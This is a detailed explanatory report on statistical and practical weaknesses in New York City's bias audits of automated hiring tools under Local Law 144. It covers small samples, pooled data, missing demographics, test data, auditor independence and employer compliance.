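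Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, used a less severe correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to at most 5% of flagged cases on average. They obtained records of about four million applications screened by pymetrics, a company whose models assess applicants on how they play online games. For each position with enough data, they checked for a ratio below 0.8 and a z of at least 1.96. Before the correction, 17.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 6.1% against Hispanic applicants. The correction reduced these figures to 10.6% and 0.8%. Bommasani and colleagues add that the uncorrected figures may matter just as much for enforcement, since the EEOC can choose to investigate only employers whose positions show adverse impact.

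Chance may also explain part of a pattern in New York's published audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected 116 of these audits for *Auditing the Audits* and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. All the low ratios came from tables by race or by race and sex combined, which have more and smaller groups than tables comparing men with women. In 41% of the sets of results with a low ratio, a group of applicants who were not white had a rate less than four-fifths of a white group's. In the rest, the disadvantaged group and the benchmark group both varied, with few clear trends. Either random variation or a mixture of tools with different biases could produce that variety, and the ratios alone are not enough to distinguish between them.

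### Leaving out the smallest groups

The Department's second draft had no exemption for small groups. In January 2023, the companies Holistic AI and retrain.ai raised the problem of small samples, and the final rule exempted categories under 2% of the data. *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers* (Mufson, Moss and Lamm, 2023) describes the exemption as consistent with the 1978 Guidelines.

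The statistical case for leaving out small groups is that a rate based on a handful of people mostly reflects chance and can become the benchmark for every other group. But a rate's reliability depends on how many people are in the group, not on their share of the pool. The four Pacific Islander men in the "culture fit" example make up 2.4% of the 168 applicants, so the auditor has to include them. In a pool of 100,000, an auditor could leave out a group of 1,900, which is large enough to measure a ratio at the median to within about 0.05.

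The exemption mainly affects the same few groups. In Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's breakdown of New York City's population by race and sex, American Indians and Alaska Natives make up about 0.2%, Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders about 0.04%, and men and women of two or more races just under 2% each. If applicants mirrored the city's population, auditors could leave out six of the 14 combined groups. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found 18 audit reports, 13 of them distinct. Under the 2% rule, the reports omitted 20% of the impact ratios, mostly those for Indigenous groups.

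Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want the city to abolish the exemption because it removes groups the law is meant to protect. DCWP still requires the summary to give an excluded group's size and its selection or scoring rate, along with the auditor's reason for the exclusion. Readers can calculate the ratio from those figures, which should limit the loss. Abolishing the exemption would put the ratio back in the table, but for a group of 10 or 20 people the ratio would mean little without an interval.

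Collecting more data would help these groups more. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) quotes the 1978 Guidelines, under which agencies faced with unreliably small numbers may consider evidence from a longer period, or from similar use of the same procedure elsewhere. In the Department's résumé-screening example, seven of 17 Native American women advance, and the 95% interval for their ratio runs from 0.44 to 1.40. Five times as many applicants, advancing at the same rates, would narrow it to between 0.61 and 1.02. But the tool or the applicants may change over a longer period, so Galdon Clavell and González Sendino would limit audits to the latest 12 months of data.

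### What a sound report shows

New York's law already requires counts, and DCWP lets auditors add to the required calculations. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, a 2025 paper on small subgroups, describes confidence intervals as a direct remedy for uncertainty in fairness measures. A report should also give the smallest gap that the sample could reliably detect. The table adds confidence intervals and the smallest detectable gap to three comparisons from the Department's résumé example. The last column shows how low the true ratio would have to be for the z-test to detect a disparity four times out of five.

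| Comparison | Advanced | Impact ratio | 95% interval | Detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women against men | 555 of 1,181; 667 of 1,390 | 0.98 | 0.90 to 1.06 | 0.89 |
| Black men against white men | 95 of 226; 215 of 412 | 0.81 | 0.67 to 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Native American women against white men | 7 of 17; 215 of 412 | 0.79 | 0.44 to 1.40 | about 0.4 |

The four-fifths rule flags only the Native American women, whose p-value is 0.37, and not the Black men, whose p-value is 0.014. The evidence of a gap is stronger for the Black men, although their gap would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The evidence also depends on the benchmark. The required ratio compares Black men with white men, the group with the highest rate. If they are compared with all other applicants instead, their ratio is 0.87 and their p-value is 0.08. Publishing a comparison with everyone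 else alongside the required ratio would show readers how much the benchmark matters.

These intervals cover only chance variation in who applied, and missing demographic data can add larger uncertainty. The formula is also unreliable for very small groups. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) instead takes its intervals from a test designed for both large and small subgroups, and averages the results across subgroups. An average is useful for comparing tools, but it can hide a large gap for one group, so a report would still need the full table.

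The detectable ratio would also clear up a confusion in the city's rule. Employers may use test data if they have too little historical data for a "statistically significant bias audit", a phrase DCWP has not tied to any specific requirement. Significance is a property of a result, and an audit of a tool that selects every group at the same rate should usually find no significant gap, however many people applied. The auditor needs to establish whether the sample is large enough to detect a gap that matters. The sample of 17 Native American women is too small, because even if the tool advanced them at half the rate of white men, an audit of that size would miss the gap more than four times in ten.

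## The applicant data behind an audit

Auditors calculate every figure from records that the employer or vendor supplies. New York's rule allows a good deal of freedom over which records to use, and many of those records lack the applicant's race or sex.

The best evidence on the records comes from Gerchick and colleagues, six researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union and three universities. They tried to collect every audit published under Local Law 144 from July 2023 to early November 2024. They knew of no public register of audits, so they searched careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and the websites of audit firms, which took hundreds of hours over 18 months. They also saved permanent copies, because some employers and auditors replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. They left out one report that disappeared before they had saved it properly.

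Researchers found 44 audit reports on the websites of 31 organizations. A report can cover several tools or jobs, and counting each combination separately gives 116 audits. None dealt only with promotions. The researchers copied the results into a single data set, checked each entry against the original by hand, and recorded what kind of data the auditor had used. Of the 44 reports, 33 (75%) used historical data from real applicants and seven (16%) used test data. The researchers could not identify the type of data in the other four (9%).

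### Which applicants count

DCWP has no specific requirements for the historical data. According to its FAQ, an auditor may limit the data to one region or period, and DCWP asks only that the summary explain why. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino point out that a company could therefore use data from anywhere. The mix of groups in some published audits led them to believe that the applicants were not from New York City, and they want the law to require data from hiring in the city.

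The impact ratio can vary by location because it depends on who applies as well as on the tool. A résumé screener that favours experience at large firms may produce a wide gap in one city and almost none in another, if the groups' work histories differ between the cities. But a national employer with few vacancies in New York may have too few local applicants for a reliable local ratio. It could publish both a local and a national ratio, with a confidence interval for each.

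The period the data covers also matters, since the law requires a new audit every year. Gerchick and colleagues found 13 reports from 2023 with a counterpart from 2024. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports, while others used newer data, sometimes mixed with older data. A second audit of the same records can't detect changes since the first, such as an update to the tool or a different set of applicants.

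Auditors also depend on the honesty of the company they audit. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino describe their clients as committed to compliance, but they want regulators to make false reporting difficult. They suggest a regulator pick a small share of audited systems at random and run each one with its developers and auditors, to check that the data came from the system in use.

### Pooling several employers

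Vendors sell the same tool to many employers, and an auditor may combine the employers' records in one audit. DCWP lets an employer rely on a pooled audit if the employer contributed its own records or is using the tool for the first time. The employers do not have to be hiring for the same type of job, and DCWP's guidance sets no minimum for how many records an employer must contribute.

Pooling produces larger samples, so chance affects the ratios less. It can also reverse the result. Suppose a lenient employer and a strict one use the same tool and have 1,000 applicants each.

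| Employer | Men selected | Women selected | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Strict | 160 of 800 (20%) | 28 of 200 (14%) | 0.70 |
| Pooled | 320 of 1,000 (32%) | 508 of 1,000 (50.8%) | 1.59 |

Women are selected at lower rates than men at both employers, and the gap is large enough to fail the four-fifths rule at each. In the pooled audit, women have the highest selection rate and an impact ratio of 1.0, and men have a ratio of 0.63. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most of the women applied to the employer that selects most applicants, while most of the men applied to the one that selects few.

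Pooling can also create a disparity that does not exist at any employer. If each employer in the example selected women and men at the same rate, 80% at one and 20% at the other, the pooled rates would be 68% for women and 32% for men.

An auditor can avoid both errors by comparing men and women within each employer before combining the results. At the men's rates, the lenient employer would have selected 640 women and the strict one 40, or 680 in total. The two employers actually selected 508 women, 0.75 times as many. This ratio lies between the two employers' separate ratios, as a fair summary should.

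The danger is smaller for tools that only produce scores. The auditor applies a single median to the whole pool, so differences in how strict employers are don't affect the result. A reversal is still possible if scores tend to be higher at one employer, for example because the tool gives higher scores to applicants for junior jobs.

A large pool can also hide one employer's results. Suppose 98,000 applicants in a pool come from employers where the tool selects half of the men and half of the women. The other 2,000 come from a single employer where it selects half of the men and a quarter of the women. If each employer has equal numbers of male and female applicants, the pooled ratio for women is 0.99. The single employer can publish that figure, although its own ratio is 0.50.

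Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of an employer's own data went into the audit on its website. In 62% of the audits, they also could not identify the job. Knowing the job matters even when all the data come from one employer, because merging a lenient department with a strict one can distort the ratio in the same way. The researchers recommend that lawmakers require auditors to explain in detail how they collected, combined and filtered the records.

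### Identical results under different names

The researchers also found results that appeared in more than one place, which they called silent duplicates. They counted two entries as duplicates if they matched on the tool, the group and the number of applications, and generally also on the impact ratio and the dates of the data. Some duplicates appeared in reports from different employers. The airline JetBlue, the bank Citizens, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington all published audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and Gerchick and colleagues think these reports likely include results from the same analyses.

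Other duplicates appeared within a single report. Burlington's report gave results for two cut-offs, one counting only the top tier of candidates as selected and the other counting the top two. The results for women of two or more races were the same at both. That can happen innocently, for instance if no one in a small group landed in the middle tier. DCI Consulting Group conducted all the audits with duplicates, and all but one described HireVue tools. The researchers could not establish the cause in every case, but they mention pooling, shared audits and coincidence as possible explanations.

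Employers can legally publish a shared result if they meet the conditions for pooling. But someone who reads the same figures on four companies' websites may assume that four auditors confirmed them, or at least that they were confirmed with four different sets of applicants. The duplicates also mean that the 116 audits contain fewer than 116 independent results.

### Test data

Employers with too little historical data may use test data instead. DCWP has set no requirements for this test data, in order "to allow for flexibility and development of best practices". The summary only has to explain why the auditor used test data and how they obtained or created it.

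Practice varied widely among the few reports that used test data. At least one auditor made up the tool's scores with a standard Python function that draws random numbers from a range. If an auditor draws 1,000 random scores this way for each of two groups, the impact ratio will practically always be above 0.8, however biased the tool may be. In an audit of an image analysis system from HackerRank, a company that runs coding tests, the test data produced the same selection rate for every group. Gerchick and colleagues doubted that results like these had anything to do with how the tools treated real applicants.

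Test data can be informative if the auditor runs realistic applications through the actual tool. Such data may be better than historical data for some purposes, because the auditor can make two applications identical except for the applicant's apparent race. DCWP's rule does not distinguish this kind of experiment from randomly generated numbers.

DCWP also points employers towards test data if they do not collect applicants' demographic information. An employer can therefore avoid an audit of its real decisions by never asking applicants about their race or sex. An employer that does ask, and has enough applicants, must use its real records.

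### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Even employers that ask applicants for their race and sex do not get an answer from everyone. According to Gerchick and colleagues, 83% of the audits reported missing race or sex data for some applicants. Applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest in several audits, including two of a matching model from the vendor Eightfold. The city's rule requires auditors to leave these applicants out of the ratios and state how many there were.

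Leaving out applicants whose demographic data is missing does not distort the ratio of selection rates if, within each group, they were selected at the same rate as the other applicants. If they were not, leaving them out can hide a disparity, even when men and women are equally willing to answer. Suppose a tool advances 60 of 100 men and 44 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.73. The employer asks applicants for their sex only after the screening. Everyone who advanced replies, but half of the rejected applicants of each sex do not. The auditor then has records of 80 men and 72 women, so the selection rates appear to be 75% and 61%, and the ratio rises to 0.81.

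Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far missing data could have changed the published ratios. For each group, they asked what would happen if every applicant of unknown race or sex belonged to it. The group's selection rate is at its lowest if the tool rejected all of these applicants and at its highest if it selected all of them:

> lowest rate = known members selected ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

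> highest rate = (known members selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known members + unknown applicants)

They then divided both rates by the published rate of the top group, which they held fixed.

Suppose a tool selected 40 of the 100 known members of a group, the top group's rate is 0.45, and there are 50 unknown applicants. The reported ratio is 0.40/0.45, or 0.89. The lowest possible rate is 40/150, or 0.27, which gives a ratio of 0.59. The highest is 90/150, or 0.60, which gives 1.33. A ratio above 1 means the group would have the highest rate and become the new benchmark. Even 12 unknown applicants could bring the ratio in this example below 0.8.

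For a very small group, the range is so wide that the reported ratio means little. If a group has four known members and the tool selected two of them, 50 applicants whose group is unknown could put its ratio anywhere from 0.08 to 2.14. The published audits often had this problem with Pacific Islander and Native American applicants.

Among audits that disclosed the number of unknown applicants, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 on this extreme assumption. When the researchers instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, that share fell to 28%. In the example above, if the group makes up a fifth of the known applicants, it would also make up ten of the 50 unknown ones, and the range would narrow to 0.81 to 1.01.

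Gerchick and colleagues think neither assumption is likely to hold in practice. They featured the extreme one because it was the least restrictive, and their review of research on demographic data suggested that people who withhold their details differ from those who give them. Still, the proportional assumption is more plausible as a description of the audits as a whole. The same 50 people cannot all be Black and all be Asian, so the 70% figure combines worst cases that could not occur together.

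Even the 28% includes every ratio that *could* be below 0.8, including those that were below 0.8 as published. It also allows for the possibility that the tool rejected every missing member of a group. If the missing members fared about as well as the known ones, few ratios would change much. The figures show that many published ratios are too uncertain to rely on, but not that 28% or 70% of them conceal a disparity.

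### Reducing the uncertainty

The most direct remedy is for more applicants to give their demographic details. An employer can ask everyone when they apply, before it has rejected anyone, and keep the answers from recruiters. Asking then would prevent the distortion in the example where the employer asked after screening. But applicants can still decline to answer, and those who expect the employer to use their race against them have a reason to.

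Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors also report selection or scoring rates for the unknown applicants. The employer already has this information, because it knows whom the tool selected even if it doesn't know their race. In the example with a reported ratio of 0.89, suppose the tool selected 20 of the 50 unknown applicants and rejected 30. The group's selection rate is lowest if all 30 rejected applicants belong to it and none of the selected ones do, which gives 40/130 and a ratio of 0.68. The rate is highest if all 20 selected applicants belong to the group and none of the rejected ones do, which gives 60/120 and a ratio of 1.11. Reporting the selection rate for unknown applicants therefore narrows the range of possible ratios from 0.59–1.33 to 0.68–1.11.

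This improvement depends on holding the top group's rate fixed, but some of the unknown applicants may belong to that group too. Suppose the top group has 100 known members, of whom the tool selected 45. If the 30 rejected unknown applicants belong to the lower group and the 20 selected ones belong to the top group, the lower group's rate is 40/130, the top group's is 65/120, and the ratio is 0.57. If the rejected applicants belong to the top group and the selected ones to the lower group, the ratio is 1.44. Once both rates can change, knowing the outcomes of the unknown applicants hardly narrows the range of possible ratios.

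Reporting the outcomes of applicants who did not give their sex would still be useful as a warning. At the employer that asked for applicants' sex after the screening, the tool advanced 104 of the 152 applicants who answered and none of the 48 who did not. A reader who saw those two figures would know not to trust the published ratio of 0.81.

An auditor could also estimate the missing information. A common method for estimating race starts with census figures on how people with the applicant's surname identify, then adjusts them for where the applicant lives. Suppose half of the people with that surname are Black and half are white, and a Black person is three times as likely as a white person to live in the applicant's neighbourhood. The probability that the applicant is Black is then 75%. The auditor can use these probabilities to estimate each group's selection rate without asking applicants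 their race.

Such estimates of race can be wrong, and the errors tend to make groups look more alike. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. The two groups are the same size, and the auditor mistakenly assigns a fifth of each to the other. If the errors are unrelated to who advanced, the apparent rates are 47% and 38%, and the ratio is 0.81. Estimated race can therefore hide a disparity that accurate data would reveal. Errors related to whether applicants advanced could push the ratio in either direction.

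DCWP does not allow auditors to use this method, and says in its FAQ that "imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit". The only reason it gives there is that historical data must come from the employer's use of the tool. Colorado's insurance regulator took the opposite approach in a 2023 draft rule, under which life insurers would estimate applicants' race or ethnicity from their names and addresses and test whether outcomes differed between groups.

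New York's ban protects applicants from having an employer guess their race, and it keeps one source of error out of the ratios. But it is hard to reconcile with the city's rule on test data, which lets an employer that lacks demographic records replace its real applicants with invented ones. An estimate with known weaknesses would be more informative than random numbers, provided the auditor labels it clearly and reports it separately from the self-reported data.

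A regulator could immediately require audits to report outcomes for applicants whose demographics are unknown, at almost no cost. Estimating race would be most useful as a check when many applicants have not reported it. Asking applicants early would be better than either, because it is the only one of these remedies that gives the auditor their actual demographic data.

### The federal form behind the categories

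Since 1966, companies with at least 100 employees have had to file the EEO-1 every year. New York's rule takes its categories from this federal workforce form. Companies report how many workers they have of each race and ethnicity, and how many of each sex work in each of ten broad job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). The form covers employees, not applicants.

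The original version of the form counted four minority groups. In a 2005 notice, the agency added a category for people of two or more races and told employers to let employees identify their own race where possible, instead of judging it by sight.

On 21 July 2026, the agency's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose abolishing the form. In the proposed rule, the EEOC (2026) argues that the reports are unnecessary for enforcing the law, burden employers, and may encourage them to discriminate to improve their figures. It also argues that requiring employers to classify people by race when no one has alleged discrimination may violate the Constitution. Former Democratic commissioners and civil rights groups objected that the agency would lose an important way to detect discrimination, according to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026). The agency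 has used the reports to set enforcement priorities and to inform some investigations.

The EEOC had not adopted a final rule when public comments closed on 24 August 2026, and the requirement stays in force until it does. Reporting had already stalled because the agency did not open its filing website in May 2026, when employers had expected it to. The law firm Littler said it was unclear whether a final rule would cancel the reports already due for 2025 or only later ones.

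Local Law 144 would remain in force if the EEO-1 form were abolished, but the city's rule requires ratios for each category that employers have to report on that form. If employers no longer had to report any, they might argue that the rule no longer specifies which groups an audit must compare. The city could prevent that dispute by listing the categories itself. The constitutional argument is harder to deal with, because a challenger could also use it against a city rule that requires audits to classify applicants by race.

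A larger concern is whether employers will keep collecting the data. *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Seyfarth, explains that employers have relied on two federal requirements, the EEO-1 and the record-keeping provisions of the 1978 Guidelines, as their legal basis for collecting applicants' race and sex. Seyfarth adds that the agency's rulemaking agenda includes a separate plan to rescind those record-keeping provisions. Some states have their own reporting requirements, and the firm expects more to follow. The EEO-1 proposal would preserve the general duty to keep personnel records for a year, according to the law firm Reed Smith. But that duty does not require employers to ask applicants about their race. If employers stop asking, more of them will be able to tell New York that they have no historical data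 to audit, and to use test data instead.

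## The auditors and the quality of their reports

Employers and vendors supply the records, but Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to evaluate them. Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 reports by 11 auditors. Holistic AI and DCI Consulting Group each produced nine (20%) and BABL AI produced seven (16%), so these three firms produced 57% of the reports.

DCI has evaluated employment tests for decades, while Holistic AI and BABL AI specialize in AI systems. Their clients include both vendors and employers, and a tool can have more than one auditor. For example, BABL AI audited the vendor Eightfold's matching model, and another firm, BLDS, audited Morgan Stanley's use of it.

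### Who hires and pays them

DCWP's independence test excludes auditors with ties to the employer, the vendor or the tool, but a company can still choose and pay its own auditor. Cen and Alur call an auditor hired this way "external" and reserve "third-party" for people the audited company does not hire, such as regulators and journalists.

Companies also pay for the audits of their own accounts, but American accountants work under much stricter rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars them from selling certain other services to a company they audit, and a national oversight board supervises them. New York has nothing similar for bias auditors. DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* includes a letter from the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, asking DCWP to set standards for them. DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors and asks only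 that auditors meet the test of independence and exercise "objective and impartial judgment".

New York's rule allows an auditor to sell advice to the client it audits. In *Bias Audits of Automated Employment Decision Tools*, a page for prospective customers, DCI offers to help them work out which laws apply to their tests and design the analysis. But an auditor who has recommended a particular analysis has some stake in defending it when the results come in.

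*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) describes the commercial pressure on auditors. A company can look for the auditor most likely to give a favourable opinion, a practice accountants call opinion shopping. Little prevents an auditor from winning business by making its audits easy to pass, and a firm with stricter standards of independence than the law requires may lose clients. All six authors work for BABL AI, an auditor in this market.

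Few companies appear to switch auditors from year to year. Among the 13 reports from 2023 with a counterpart from 2024, the only identifiable change was at the vendor Covey, which moved from Conductor AI to Idiro Analytics. Companies could still be shopping for favorable opinions, because they can compare auditors before their first audit. An auditor who hopes to keep a client also has a reason to be lenient.

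### Four kinds of work

For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 people between July 2023 and January 2024 about how the law worked in practice. Eleven provided audits. The others included consultants and people from an employment platform and a company that develops hiring tools. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published reports did not take part, so the interviews are better evidence of what problems exist than of how common they are.

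The interviewees described four kinds of work, and some did more than one:

- **Pre-audit services.** These firms get a company ready for an audit, for instance by improving how it collects and manages applicant data.
- **Audits.** The auditor analyses the data and writes the report.
- **Additional services.** Some auditors also advise clients on reducing a disparity or complying with the law.
- **Certification.** A certifier checks whether an audit followed an appropriate procedure.

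Two interviewees said that broader consulting on responsible AI paid better than audits, which a client may need only once a year.

They disagreed about which of these people count as auditors. Some saw no conflict between auditing a client and advising it. Two who prepared companies for audits refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor should deliver a verdict and give no advice. Another auditor wanted looser independence rules because they had found that working closely with clients improved the clients' data and therefore the audit. Better data is a benefit, but an auditor who has helped a client organize its records then judges work that is partly the auditor's own.

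Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit and argued that the department was independent. DCWP's guidance rules this out because anyone who works for the employer is not independent.

Auditors had no agreed qualification either. Interviewees cited backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology. One firm followed an international standard that accountants use for assurance work outside financial statements. These skills are relevant to different parts of an audit, so a statistician may miss that an employer has misunderstood its own hiring process, and a psychologist may miss a fault in the software.

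### Getting the data

The law puts its duties on employers, but vendors often hold the data. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors resisted handing it over because they wanted to protect their technology or considered the records sensitive. Non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers also made the data harder to get. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to obtain it.

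Local Law 144 does not specify what access an auditor must have, and Gerchick and colleagues found that the published reports typically did not disclose what access the auditors had. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning that they can submit inputs of their choice and observe the outputs without seeing the code. An auditor could then change one detail of an application and attribute any change in the score to the tool. Auditors who receive only a file of past results can't run this test, and may not know whether the company left anything out.

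One auditor said that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows" of data "that would give stellar results", though the auditor said they would never do so. Other interviewees reported that some auditors still guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which DCWP forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed that half of its applicants were women. If an auditor assigned the sexes at random on that basis, the impact ratio in a large sample would be close to 1 however biased the tool was.

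Clients were often reluctant to accept a bad result. One auditor compared their reactions to the stages of grief, starting with the client suggesting that they had sent the wrong data. This explanation can be honest, since data errors are common, but a client could also use it to replace the records with more flattering ones. If the report listed every data set the auditor received and the reason for each replacement, readers could judge whether the replacements were justified.

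### What the reports contain

Just over half (53%) of the audits in Gerchick and colleagues' collection had at least one ratio below 0.8, partly because each audit contains many ratios. When the researchers counted each table (by sex, by race or by both) as a separate set of results, only 23% of the sets had a ratio that low. In the 13 distinct reports behind *Null Compliance*, 96% of the individual ratios were above 0.8. These figures are compatible because an audit with 20 ratios has a 56% chance of containing at least one low ratio if 4% of ratios are low and scattered at random.

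The audits also had gaps and apparent errors.

| Problem | Share of audits | What the city's rule says |
|---|---|---|
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% | The formula cannot produce one |
| No date of first use | 86% | The employer must publish it |
| No job or position named | 62% | No explicit requirement |
| No auditor named | 3.4% | No explicit requirement |

Ratios above 1 are less widespread than they appear in the table. All but one of the audits with such ratios were DCI's audits of HireVue tools for JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. DCI produced nine of the 44 reports, so at most ten reports can contain them. DCI explained that the way it combined data sometimes made the benchmark a group other than the one with the highest rate. In the remaining audit, the benchmark appeared to be the highest rate among groups that made up more than 2% of the data, and a smaller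 group had a higher rate.

A ratio above 1 can come from a sensible method. In the earlier example of a lenient and a strict employer, women had the highest pooled selection rate, although both employers selected men at a higher rate. An auditor might choose women as the benchmark because of the pooled rates, and then compare men and women within each employer. If each employer had selected men at the rate it selected women, the two would have selected 232 men. They selected 320, so the men's ratio would be 1.38. This ratio describes the two employers better than the pooled ratio of 0.63, but it does not follow the city's formula, and readers could easily take it for a mistake.

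The 86% figure overstates how many employers broke the rule requiring a date, because some of the audits came from the websites of vendors, who don't have to give one. When an employer leaves out the date, a reader can't check whether it was already using the tool before its first audit.

In some tables, the selection rate did not equal the number of people selected divided by the number who applied. Rounding may explain part of the mismatch, because auditors often gave rates to only two decimal places. Rounding distorts ratios most when employers select few applicants. If a tool advances 24 of 1,000 men and 16 of 1,000 women, both rates round to 0.02. The ratio of the rounded rates is 1.0, but the true ratio is 0.67. In other cases the researchers could find no clear reason for the mismatch and left the figures as published.

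The impact ratios for two HackerRank tools could mislead readers even if calculated correctly, because "selection" by these tools is not the outcome a candidate wants. One tool detects plagiarism and the other analyses images. If a plagiarism detector flags 10% of men and 5% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.5, which would normally suggest that the tool disadvantages women. Here it means that the tool flags women half as often as men. Gerchick and colleagues excluded both tools from their analysis of ratios for this reason.

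### Claims that a tool has passed

New York's law does not require employers to prove that their hiring software is free from racial and gender bias, though some news outlets reported that it did when enforcement began in 2023. Some companies have described their audits in similar terms. The vendor Sense announced that it had passed a bias audit, which it said ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". As far as Gerchick and colleagues could tell, the public version of the audit did not state how many applicants were in each group or whether any demographic data was missing.

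Warden AI, an auditor, gave the vendor Beamery a dashboard that marked results green, yellow or red. Every result was green, meaning "clear", but the audit relied entirely on test data. BABL AI judged that Eightfold's matching model "passed" its audit standards in both 2023 and 2024, although the vast majority of applicants had no demographic data on record. The researchers found no published BABL AI audit that gave a verdict of "failed".

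The collection has only seven BABL AI reports, so the absence of failures is weak evidence that the firm is lenient. Its clients may have fixed problems before the audit ended, or withheld bad reports. The verdict also means less than a job applicant would probably assume, as the firm's method shows.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues call BABL AI's method a criterion audit. The auditor checks a system against a public list of verifiable conditions drawn from a law or standard and gives an opinion on whether it meets each one. The client submits documents, which the auditor verifies, for instance by watching the client repeat a calculation. The auditor then publishes the outcome and issues a certificate.

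For Local Law 144, BABL AI has 14 criteria in three groups:

- **Disparate impact.** Eight criteria cover the tool, the data, the demographic categories, the choice of selection or scoring rate, the impact ratios and the significance calculations.
- **Governance.** The client must have someone accountable for the risk of disparate impact, define that person's duties and show that the person has carried them out.
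- **Risk assessment.** The client must have identified and evaluated the ways in which the tool could produce bias.

The client has to disclose its impact ratios, but no criterion sets a minimum, so a tool with a ratio of 0.33 could pass if the client had calculated the ratio properly and met the other conditions. "Passed" describes how well the client examined and managed the tool, but a job applicant could easily read it as a finding that the tool treats groups equally.

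The additional reviews can still improve the statistics. Lam and colleagues give the example of a tool that displays candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page. A risk assessment that identified this would prompt the auditor to ask whether the published rates reflect who reached the first page, which applying the median formula alone would not do.

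The method's main weakness is that the client does the testing. Lam and colleagues prefer this partly because it is efficient and partly because auditors may judge their own tests poorly. They accept that direct testing by auditors may protect better against an auditor who approves whatever the client submits. Given how much trouble auditors have getting complete data, that protection seems worth the extra effort, at least for a sample of the results. Lam and colleagues also acknowledge that companies could study the criteria to game the audit.

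New York City's law defines a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" that must include disparate-impact testing but can cover more. However, a client who wants only to comply has no reason to pay for a broader audit. Lam and colleagues argue that the law's narrow focus on publishing ratios limits what their method can achieve, since no one has to act on the results.

BABL AI would profit from a requirement for governance and risk reviews. Other critics of the city's formula also work for firms that sell audits: Filippi and colleagues at Holistic AI, and Galdon Clavell and González Sendino at Eticas. The teams that conducted the interviews and collected the 116 audits come mainly from universities, research institutes and the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns on civil rights. Some of the interviewers had also submitted comments on the city's draft rule.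 Despite their different interests, the BABL AI team and both of these teams agree that an audit needs more than impact ratios and that auditors need clearer standards.

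## Which employers audit and publish

An employer decides for itself whether Local Law 144 applies to its tool. It does not have to report the decision to DCWP, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. Some employers have also commissioned an audit that the law required but did not publish the results.

### Deciding whether the law applies

Part of the decision concerns the software. A briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), quotes the definition, which covers tools derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". The law's text, published by New York City, excludes everyday software such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters. Groves and colleagues add that a formula is also exempt if people set its weights by hand, even in order to discriminate.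 For example, a score that deducts ten points for every gap in a work history is exempt if a manager chose the deduction, but the law may apply if a program learned it from past hiring decisions.

Whether an employer needs an audit also depends on how it uses the tool's output. To "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, the output has to be the only factor, count for more than any other single factor, or overrule a conclusion reached without it. These tests describe the employer's hiring process, not the software. Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer and combine its score with experience and an interview. The first gives the score a weight of 40% and the other two factors 30% each. The second gives experience 40%, and the score and interview 30% each. Someone who applied to both would get the same score, but only the first employer would need an audit.

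The weight an employer assigns to a tool can also differ from the tool's influence on the ranking. Suppose an employer adds up three ratings out of ten, one each from the tool, an interviewer and a manager who reads the résumé. The interviewer and the manager give almost everyone a seven or an eight, while the tool's scores run from one to ten. The two people's combined ratings then rarely differ by more than two points between candidates, so a candidate whom the tool scores three points higher almost always finishes ahead. The tool largely determines the ranking, yet the employer can argue that it is exempt because all three ratings count equally.

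In January 2023, DCWP received 46 comments in the last round of consultation on its rule. Groves and colleagues analysed them and found that civil society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry commenters wanted to keep it. People who knew how the law was drafted told the researchers that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken the definition, which one interviewee said "creates huge loopholes". The researchers conclude that most companies came to consider their tools exempt, although no one has counted how many did.

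### A search of 391 employers

For *Null Compliance*, researchers recruited 155 students from a large class at Cornell University and trained them to look for audits as a job seeker would. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

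| Employers | Number | Posted an audit report | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With openings in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without openings there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
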